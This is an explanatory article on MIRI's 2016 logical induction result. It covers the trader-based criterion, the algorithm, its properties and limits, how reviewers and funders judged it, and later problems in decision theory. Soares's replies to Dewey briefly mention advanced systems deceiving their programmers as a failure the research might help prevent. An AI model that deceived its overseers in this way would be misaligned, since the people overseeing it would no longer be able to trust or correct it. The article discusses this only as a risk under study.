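# MIRI's 2016 logical induction result and its later place in MIRI's agenda

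## Uncertainty about mathematics and what the 2016 paper proved

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) stated one condition that such probabilities should meet, proved that a computer program can meet it, and derived many further properties from it. The five authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, founded in 2000 and concerned with the risk from AI systems smarter than humans.

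MIRI's research programme at the time, agent foundations, sought a theory of how an ideal agent should reason and decide. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that testing alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, and that the designers would also need an exact description of the problem the system has to solve. Their model was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searched the whole tree of possible moves. No machine could run it, but practical chess programs used its concepts. Soares and Fallenstein included logical uncertainty in their list of problems because an agent predicting the result of a plan or the behaviour of a program often knows all the rules but lacks the time to work out their consequences. Probability theory and game theory both assume that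 the agent has already worked them out.

### Why ordinary probability theory fails

Someone can know exactly which program a computer runs and still not know what it will print. If the program's input depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, they have to look at the coin to find out. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, they can find out by thinking for longer, because the answer already follows from what they know. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty.

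Probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical claims that can be proved or refuted. One of its laws holds that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that B is true. Then B follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every claim implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, every provable claim must have probability 1 from the start, and every refutable claim must have probability 0.

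*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016), an explanation for mathematicians, describes the problem in another way. Probabilities that obey the usual laws and give the axioms probability 1 amount to a probability distribution over all the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A provable claim holds in every one of those structures, so it gets probability 1. A reasoner with these probabilities can be unsure only of claims that the axioms leave undecided. It can't be unsure about any digit of π, because the axioms settle them all.

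The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the difficulty by 1950. Several authors proposed versions of an obvious fix, which is to apply the law only after someone has proved that A implies B. This does not answer the central question of what the probabilities should be before anyone has found a proof.

MIRI had been working on that question from two directions. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Nate Soares's announcement of the release, its researchers wanted one method that would pick up patterns in what is provable, such as two claims about a program excluding each other, and another that would pick up statistical patterns, such as the digits of π looking random. Neither was too hard to achieve alone, but to the researchers' surprise, their simple algorithms for the two tasks seemed quite incompatible. Logical induction came out of Scott Garrabrant's attempt to find a single method that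 did both.

### Prices, traders and the criterion

The central idea comes from betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has proved one theorem that the reasoner has not can win for certain. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard by requiring only that no bookmaker who computes quickly can win without limit on a limited stake.

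"Logical Induction" divides time into days. A *deductive process* is a computable procedure that outputs proved sentences. The set of sentences it has output by day n, written Dₙ, is finite and never loses a sentence as n increases. In the paper's standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

Each day the reasoner posts a price between zero and one dollar for a share in each sentence, and it has to buy and sell at that price. A share is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents expresses a probability of 70%.

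A *trader* is a strategy that determines which sentences to buy or sell shares of each day, and how many, given all prices up to and including that day's. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price may cause only a tiny change in the order. The criterion concerns a trader only if a computer can write out its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

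The remaining notion is *exploitation*. Many sentences are still unsettled on any given day, so a trader's holdings that day have a range of possible values. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. The worlds still in play on day n are those that make everything in Dₙ true and follow the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each of these worlds gives a value to the trader's cash and shares together. The trader exploits the prices if the set of these values, over all days and all worlds still in play on each day, is bounded below and unbounded above.

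Valuing the shares in worlds, instead of waiting for them to pay out, can reveal mistakes that payouts never would. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ, so shares in either sentence never pay out. A trader spends five dollars on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once the deductive process has emitted "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least ten dollars in every remaining world, a gain of at least five dollars.

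The *logical induction criterion* is then short: no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. Any sequence of prices that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

The digits of π illustrate the criterion. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. A trader sells one share for 30 cents and waits until the deductive process has settled the digit. If it is a 7, the trader pays out a dollar and loses 70 cents; otherwise it keeps the 30 cents as profit. It then sells a share in a later digit and repeats the process. If sevens make up a tenth of these digits, the average gain is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 70 = 20 cents a share, or about 200 dollars after a thousand sales. An unlucky run can put the trader only so far behind, because it has only one bet open at a time and would break even if three digits in ten were sevens. Its losses are therefore bounded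 while its gains can grow without limit, so a logical inductor cannot post such prices forever. At 11 cents, the same trader still earns an average of one cent a share. Below 10 cents, a trader can profit by buying instead. The price must therefore tend to 10 cents.

On day n, a polynomial-time trader has enough time to compute the nth digit of π, so against such traders the price would have to approach the right answer, not 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any such computation to keep up. Their theorem also assumes that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the prices, can select an infinite set of these digits in which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. This is a plausible guess for π, but when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved even that all ten digits are equally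 common in the long run. The 10-cent price applies only until the deductive process reaches a particular digit, after which the price of that sentence goes to zero or one dollar.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove by construction that for every deductive process there are computable prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This is not obvious, since the same prices must work against all such traders at once.

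In a simple case, one trader buys and sells shares in a single sentence, and the algorithm can read the trader's strategy for the day in advance. At a price of p dollars, the trader wants to buy 3 − 5p shares, where a negative number means selling. It buys half a share at 50 cents, sells half a share at 70 cents, and does nothing at 60 cents. If the algorithm posts 60 cents, the trader gains nothing, whether the sentence is true or false.

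To find such a price in general, "Logical Induction" defines an adjustment that adds the trader's order to the price and limits the result to between zero and one. In the example, the adjustment turns p into 3 − 4p, so 50 cents becomes one dollar, 70 cents becomes 20 cents, and 60 cents stays the same. A price that the adjustment leaves unchanged, called a fixed point, is always safe. At that price, the trader either places no order, buys at one dollar, the most a share can be worth, or sells at zero. A trader who wants one share at any price, for instance, drives the price to one dollar and pays it.

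With k sentences, the prices form a point in a k-dimensional cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every continuous map from such a cube to itself has a fixed point, which is why traders must satisfy the continuity condition. If a trader buys one share at any price below 60 cents and sells one at any price from 60 cents up, the adjustment sends the lower prices to one dollar and the higher ones to zero, so there is no fixed point.

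Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the exact point may not be a fraction that a computer can write down. So the algorithm searches through fractional prices by brute force until it finds some at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gain therefore stays below one dollar, however many days pass.

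However, there are infinitely many polynomial-time traders, and adding up their orders would not work because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget. For a budget of b dollars, it scales down each day's order only as much as needed to keep the trader's debt from exceeding b dollars in any world not yet ruled out. It stops the trader from trading once its losses have reached b dollars in any such world. A trader that would never have lost that much trades as before. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its trades unchanged.

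The next step combines all these traders into one. No general test can determine which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every program with every polynomial as a time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit places no order that day. The kth trader on the list joins on day k. The combination includes a copy of it for every budget of b dollars, weighted by 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the total possible losses to two dollars. If any one trader exploits the prices, the combination does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unbounded gains and loses at most two dollars on all the others.

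Each day the algorithm works out what the combined trader would do and searches for prices that limit its profit. The combined trader earns less than a dollar in total, so it does not exploit the market, and hence neither does any polynomial-time trader. As Oscar Cunningham noted in the discussion under Yuan's post, the combined trader is computable but not in polynomial time, so its existence does not contradict the criterion.

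### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that might be desirable in reasoning under logical uncertainty, most of them from earlier literature. They designed the algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. Most of the proofs assume that the prices lack a property, then describe a trader who gets rich by exploiting that flaw. Below, Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

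The price of every sentence converges to a limit, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These limits are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and if φ and ψ exclude each other, the limit for "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limits. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute ends strictly between 0 and 1. If its price sank to zero, a trader with one dollar could keep buying shares, the first for at most 50 cents, the second for at most 25, and so on. Since no proof ever rules the sentence out, the trader's possible winnings would grow without bound.

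Eventually giving probability 1 to exactly the theorems is a modest achievement by itself, since a reasoner can do it by pricing every sentence at zero and raising the price to one dollar when a proof appears. The result is interesting because of how the prices behave before the proofs appear.

**Provability induction** is the result that if a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability a logical inductor gives φₙ on day n, tends to 1. The theorems must be quick to write down, but their proofs can be any length. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms cannot prove this in general. The sentences "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" are easy to list, so a logical inductor learns to give the nth one a probability near 1 by day n, perhaps long before anyone could finish running the program on that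 input. Its probabilities for the three separate outputs also come to add up to 1. *Logical Induction* compares this with the position of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas only slowly but had reason to trust new ones after enough earlier ones had held up. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen drew a broader consequence. If mathematicians have a procedure for making good guesses and a polynomial-time program can copy it, a trader can bet on those guesses, and the inductor's prices must become at least as accurate.

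The 2016 paper includes a theorem about calibration. Suppose a polynomial-time program lists sentences that the axioms decide, and the reasoner gives infinitely many of them a probability near 80%. If the share of true sentences among those converges, it converges to about 80%. The share does not always converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a block are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit. Fifty percent is the right probability for each sentence, but the running share of true ones is far above 50% after a long block of true sentences and may be far below it after the next long block of false ones. For such lists, the theorem guarantees only that the running share keeps returning close to the stated probability.

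A logical inductor comes to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Its prices are computable, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between two bounds a and b by a small margin, then the price on day n of the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b" is close to one dollar. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies clearly outside the bounds, that price is close to zero. The errors vanish as n grows.

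The hard case is a sentence that amounts to "my probability for this is below 50% on day n". If its price is clearly under 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, it is false and everyone should sell. "Logical Induction" proves that Pₙ of the nth such sentence tends to 50%. The prices end up so close to 50 cents that no polynomial-time trader can profit from guessing which side they fall on. The continuity condition matters again here, because a continuous trader cannot react to an arbitrarily small difference in price.

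**Self-trust.** Let "later" stand for a day that one can compute efficiently from n. Roughly, a logical inductor's probability for φ today, on the supposition that its later probability for φ will be above p, is at least p:

Pₙ(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

where the sign ≳ allows for an error that vanishes as n grows. If the reasoner now thinks φ unlikely and learns only that it will one day be 95% sure of φ, it goes to at least about 95% at once. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the later price passes p. A sharp cut-off would make the statement false. If φ reads "my later probability for φ will be below 50%", then on the supposition that the later probability is 50% or more, φ is simply false, and the reasoner should defy its later self.

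MIRI had a special interest in this result because Soares and Fallenstein had listed the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that reasons better than it does. They named this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, an agent that relies on formal proof cannot prove its own axioms consistent, so it cannot vouch for a successor that uses the same ones. Self-trust avoids this obstacle by using probabilities instead of proof, but only for one reasoner and its own future.

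### The limits that the authors state

The algorithm is "theoretical rather than practical", in MIRI's words, because each day it simulates a growing number of programs, called traders, and then tries lists of prices until one works. The authors did not try to make it efficient, and they did not specify its running time, which depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions.

The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how soon they take hold are poor or missing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no usable bound can exist for one important case. If a computable rule gave, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1, one could find out whether any sentence is provable by watching its price. This is impossible for theories strong enough to describe computer programs. Another theorem shows that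 the criterion barely constrains prices on any particular day, since a logical inductor remains one even if every price on the 23rd day is set to zero. A user therefore cannot tell from the five properties above how far to rely on today's prices.

Logical inductors lack some of the seventeen desired properties. One missing property is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner sees more of its instances. Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown in 2013 that no computable method can combine this property with the open-mindedness and coherence of logical inductors. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues also concede that the way the algorithm updates its probabilities "is not very transparent".

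The most awkward gap for a theory of agents may be that the algorithm does not choose which questions to work on. It takes in whatever the deductive process outputs and assigns a probability to every sentence its traders trade on. An agent that must decide something by tomorrow would want to focus on the few mathematical questions that bear on the decision and stop once the answer is clear enough to act on, but logical induction has no way to do either.

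## How MIRI and outside reviewers judged the result in 2016 and 2017

The paper was the "big announcement" in MIRI's *October 2016 Newsletter* (2016), and in its review of the year MIRI called the framework "possibly our most significant technical result to date". The October newsletter also reported a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy made the grant despite "strong reservations". It tentatively thought that MIRI's theoretical research could do little to reduce the risk from AI compared with other work it might fund.

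### Why MIRI valued the result

In 2015 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. They were how to:

- reason well, in the long run, about mathematical claims that one has not had time to settle
- identify the best available decision, given a model of the world and a goal
- learn about an environment from inside it
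- work out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reason about the behaviour of smarter reasoners

In October 2016 he counted logical induction as serious progress on two of these, maybe three.

The progress on smarter reasoners surprised MIRI, which had planned to put Vingean reflection aside in 2016 because it had seen no major advance there since 2012 and expected to need new tools first. MIRI then found that logical induction solved several outstanding problems about agents that have to trust successors like themselves, and took this as evidence that logical uncertainty lies near the centre of several puzzles about intelligence. This is probably the best evidence MIRI had at the time, since a good mathematical definition often proves useful for problems its inventors did not have in mind.

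Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, explained why an organisation concerned with safety should want such a theory. He expected any generally intelligent system to face logical uncertainty. For example, a function might take an AI's next action and return a score for how good the world would then be. Its definition settles every score, but no machine can compute them all, so the AI has to guess at mathematical facts when it chooses an action. Engineers can use ordinary probability theory to analyse how a system copes with missing information, and Soares wanted a counterpart for limited computation. He doubted that anyone could make a system's abstract reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of it. He did not expect advanced AI systems to run on formal logic, and used it only because it already gave mathematicians a developed language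 for claims such as "this program outputs 7".

### How mathematicians responded

Yuan, writing a week after the paper's release, hoped it would shed light on the informal probabilistic arguments mathematicians make about hard conjectures. Yuan had done an unpaid internship at MIRI in 2013 and some paid tutoring of its staff, and so was not a complete outsider. MIRI (2016) also pointed readers to a discussion on the blog of computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had never worked with MIRI. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Aaronson thought the paper was important and theoretically interesting.

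In the discussion under Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield doubted that logical induction would help much to explain what gives a mathematician reasoned confidence in a conjecture, because it cannot look for evidence that bears on a particular claim. Following George Pólya, he thought that this confidence often came from analogy. Leonhard Euler, for example, found the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on by treating sin(x)/x as if it were a polynomial, which one can write as a product of factors given by its zeros. The theorem that justifies this step came much later.

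Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of the paper, answered that a logical inductor does learn one kind of analogy. Suppose a fast program lists sentences φ₁, φ₂, … about one kind of mathematical object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … about another. All of them are hard to decide, but φₙ and ψₙ are usually both true or both false. The price of φₙ then approaches the price of ψₙ, except where pricing them differently gives better predictions. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper sentence and selling the more expensive one.

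The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matched lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed and relied instead on his broader argument about guessing procedures that a fast program can copy. That argument may apply to Euler's procedure too, but it does not explain how the procedure works, which was Corfield's question. Yuan thought this question belonged more to cognitive science, while the paper concerned how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power ought to think.

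### Open Philanthropy's reviews of the earlier papers

Open Philanthropy reached its view of MIRI shortly before the paper came out. It asked MIRI for some of its best recent work and received five papers or results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) and four technical advisers divided the written papers among themselves. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

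Logical induction was one of the five, but MIRI had not yet written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and one adviser, Paul Christiano, saw a presentation and reviewed it. The 2016 verdict was therefore based mostly on earlier papers. Open Philanthropy said it would remain uncertain about logical induction until it could review a written version.

The reviewers found the work as a whole "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though they thought better of a paper on theorem-proving software. The advisers compared the total output with what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks,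 produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Two of the papers led directly to logical induction, each covering one of the two methods that MIRI had at first been unable to combine. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between claims. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one outside reviewer asked how someone who has to decide soon could know whether the algorithm's current probability was near its final value, and suspected that no program could work this out. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a limit of this kind for logical induction.

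One of the advisers objected that the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* described how powerful a reasoner is, not how safe. A system that misses some pattern can still be safe if it is appropriately uncertain. Meeting the conditions, meanwhile, does not prevent a system from being certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. Logical induction answers part of this objection, because its probabilities become well calibrated, but only in the long run. The adviser preferred research like a recent fix to Q-learning, a method by which AI systems learn which actions bring reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how much reward actions will bring, and a modified version corrected the fault.

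The other precursor, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, was about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another found gaps in the main proof, and thought it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original question came from a lack of it.

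Soares agreed with much of this. He wrote that neither paper was compelling alone, and that MIRI was interested in the conflict between their methods. His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications of the proof. Soares also pointed out that earlier ideal methods could not run on any computer, so even an impractically slow algorithm was progress. The best known of these methods, Solomonoff induction, makes predictions by weighing every program that could have produced the data. He thought the Q-learning research was worthwhile too, but expected machine learning researchers to do such work without MIRI's help.

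Before the reviews, Soares estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would call the paper on delays "good" and a 20% chance that they would say the same of *Inductive Coherence*. The accuracy of these forecasts is little evidence either way about the value of the work because, as Open Philanthropy noted, MIRI had expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

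Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its judgement. Christiano, who had thought about the relevant topics for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise that MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving AI the right values when few others were working on it.

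### Lewis's criticism and the publication record

Gregory Lewis drew a harsher conclusion in October 2016. He was writing for other effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them donated to MIRI. Lewis thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair in some respects, but he could hardly imagine a fairer hearing than the one Open Philanthropy had given. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If MIRI could not persuade them, he thought it more likely that its research was misdirected or not very good than that the reviewers had failed to understand it. He gave little weight to the praise on blogs, which he thought came from people already close to MIRI.

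Soares replied that there had been a misunderstanding about what the reviews could show. MIRI had sent the two precursors because of the conflict between them, not because either was technically impressive. It had also submitted a paper written for academic readers, which Open Philanthropy did not review. Soares blamed himself for explaining MIRI's reasons badly to Dewey.

Lewis was not persuaded. He bet Carl Shulman, another effective altruist, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The winner would choose which charity got the money.

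Lewis wanted to see published papers and respect from other researchers. MIRI said it was submitting *Logical Induction* to journals. Garrabrant and colleagues had posted the paper online on 12 September 2016, and they revised it four times, the last in December 2020. The shorter 2017 version appeared in the proceedings of TARK, an academic conference on rationality and knowledge. But MIRI did not share Lewis's priorities. Soares counted the time spent writing up results, including this one, among MIRI's main mistakes of the year, and MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

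### Dewey's estimate and the replies

In 2017 Dewey published his own argument about highly reliable agent design, the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete, principled description of reasoning and decision-making. Logical uncertainty is one of its topics. He began with the best version of MIRI's case he could construct. People may be unable to intervene in an AI system once it passes a certain level of capability. Designers without a satisfying description of how the system should reason will probably make many mistakes, including ones they cannot foresee, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic. They should therefore work out that description first.

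Dewey agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of how it works that gave them confidence in it. He doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide such a description, and put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI systems at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real system. The nearest precedents were Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an ideal agent based on it, and neither seemed to have helped in this way. Even if one could describe a neural network as an approximation to some ideal reasoner, that might not help anyone understand how the network works or fails.

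He also thought a very promising theory would have won more support among AI researchers. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help researchers build safe systems if they did little other safety research.

But Dewey was about 75% confident that other research looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would not have to copy human judgement perfectly. Dewey quoted Christiano's argument that even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A roughly correct system would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would lead it towards what they want. If researchers did need a deeper theory, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal the need. Dewey lowered his estimate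 for MIRI's theory to about 10% after accounting for such alternatives.

He did not conclude that funders should stop supporting it. Few others would do the work if MIRI stopped, and he thought MIRI's size at the time was about right for finding out whether the theory mattered more than it seemed.

Soares called Dewey's version of MIRI's case a decent summary but corrected it in places. He expected most serious flaws to produce a system that did not work, or one whose developers could see the problem without knowing how to fix it. He worried more about early design choices that look small but make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the early 1970s decision to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later.

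He also thought AIXI was a poor test of what theory can do, because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He saw the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as better examples of useful theory. When Dewey asked which failures the research would prevent, Soares answered that open problems usually didn't match failures in a simple way. He expected a better general understanding to help with many failures at once, such as systems deceiving their programmers. He may be right, but this makes MIRI's case harder to test, because no single failure would clearly count for or against it.

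Part of the trouble was that people defended the research in different ways. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four claims about how it might help:

- **Incidental utility:** the research improves understanding of some safety problems, whether or not it is the most important research to do.
- **Deconfusion:** nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about what reasoning and agency are. Clearer concepts would help even without an exact theory.
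- **Precise specification:** an exact theory would allow people to build at least one advanced AI system whose reasoning they understand.
- **Prediction:** an exact theory would allow people to predict roughly what any advanced AI system will do, even one built by methods they do not understand.

Soares argued mainly for deconfusion. He also published an email, written before the 2016 reviews, in which his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky did the same. Yudkowsky expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems so clearly that people could see they were unsolved. He thought the complicated parts of a solution would not carry over to real AI systems.

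Dewey's point about axioms and neural networks counts most against precise specification and prediction. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though MIRI's Abram Demski expected people to be able to build agents from the ground up one day. There are other objections to deconfusion. Richard Ngo pointed out that machine learning research can also clear up confusion, and Rohin Shah argued that an inexact theory is too many steps removed from real systems to help align them. Logical induction fits the deconfusion argument best, because it gives an exact meaning to good reasoning about unproved claims even though nobody could build a useful system from its algorithm.

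### The grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the rate of its first grant, and Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It made the grant largely because of a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

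On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One expert's enthusiasm is weak evidence that a theorem matters for safety. It does count against the argument, made by both Dewey and Lewis, that the silence of good researchers outside MIRI's circle showed they saw little in its work.

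Lewis lost his bet, and Shulman had the $1,000 sent to MIRI. Lewis accepted that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

### Where the two views part

Three disagreements remained, and some of the people involved had said what would change their minds.

One question was whether logical induction would lead to further results. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence*, which preceded it, had found no deep insight there that would carry over to other problems. MIRI, however, had already used logical induction on Vingean reflection and begun to apply it to decision theory. Soares hoped that outsiders would find MIRI's mathematical intuitions easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

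The two sides also disagreed about whether such a theory would describe the AI systems that people build. Soares accepted that, by default, nobody would have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he thought basic research could change which kind of system came first, and he suspected that Open Philanthropy's advisers considered this harder than he did. Dewey said successful attempts to apply such theories to existing AI systems would be most likely to make him raise his estimate.

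The last disagreement was about whether other safety research could succeed without the theory. Dewey would have become more hopeful about MIRI's work if training AI on human reasoning had run into serious problems. Soares said he would think MIRI less important if academia and industry turned out to be doing all the necessary research.

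## What later research did with logical induction

In 2016 Soares hoped that outsiders would come to judge MIRI by the problems it solved or failed to solve. MIRI was already rating its own progress in each research area every year, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and comparing the rating with an earlier prediction. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* collects the figures. Soares made the predictions for 2015 to 2017, he and Scott Garrabrant rated the progress, and Garrabrant made the predictions for 2018. Predictions are in brackets below. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.

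| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | (3) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | (3) |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | (2) |

Soares and Garrabrant were rating their own organisation, and both had co-written the 2016 paper. A year's score depends mostly on its most important result, so the drop to 2 in 2017 mainly means that nothing comparable to logical induction followed that year, as Soares had predicted. The scores for Vingean reflection are better evidence of whether the result led to others. Soares had expected almost no progress there in 2016, and the progress made was mainly the work on self-trust.

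### Trusting a future self and choosing an action

Self-trust gave MIRI a workable form of Vingean reflection, because a logical inductor can rely on its later beliefs without predicting them. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to planning a drive through a new city, where the driver picks a route without planning every step and trusts their later self to handle the rest. But self-trust concerns beliefs, and an agent also has to act. They wrote that results on Vingean reflection had so far covered only limited ways of deciding, such as accepting any option that is good enough.

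Choosing an action raises a problem that logical induction does not solve. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and knows that it will take the $5. To work out what taking the $10 would bring, it would usually divide the probability of "I take the $10 and gain $10" by the probability of "I take the $10". Both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined.

A betting market does not solve this problem. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is called off whenever it takes the $5. If the market's initial prices imply that taking the $10 brings nothing, the agent takes the $5 every time, so traders who know better never profit. Garrabrant himself described this obstacle in 2017.

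Searching longer for proofs can lead an agent to a worse choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes $5 if it finds a proof that doing so would bring it more than taking $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5. S would then be true, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. The agent can prove all this about itself. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So an agent that searches for long enough finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

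One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at moments it cannot predict, so that bets on every action sometimes pay out. Demski and Garrabrant object that an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a habit. In their example, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it. But if the applicant learned from this that stealing is worthwhile, the interviewer would notice and not hire them.

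### The attempt at a Bayesian version

In standard Bayesian reasoning, an agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible worlds, and rules out the worlds that conflict with what it learns. Logical inductors do not learn this way, and MIRI's researchers also looked for a version that did. One possible use was in updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. The earlier self must therefore be able to foresee everything the agent might learn. Demski and Garrabrant list combining this theory with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

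If a reasoner takes the obvious approach of starting with a prior over mathematical claims and ruling out worlds as proofs arrive, someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can push its beliefs up and down. Suppose the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% and an unrelated sentence ψ only 20%, though ψ is a theorem. Someone who knows that ψ is a theorem first reveals a proof that φ implies ψ. This rules out the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false, which had 40% of the probability, so φ falls to 10/60, or about 17%. The person then reveals a proof that "not φ" implies ψ, and φ returns to 50%. Using another such theorem and revealing the two proofs in the opposite order raises φ to about 83%, then returns it to 50%.

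Every statement revealed is true, and there are always more such theorems to reveal. No program can separate all theorems from all refutable sentences, so no computable reasoner can give every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable sentence a probability below 50%. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, a computable prior does not contain "a single correct hypothesis", so its beliefs can swing forever.

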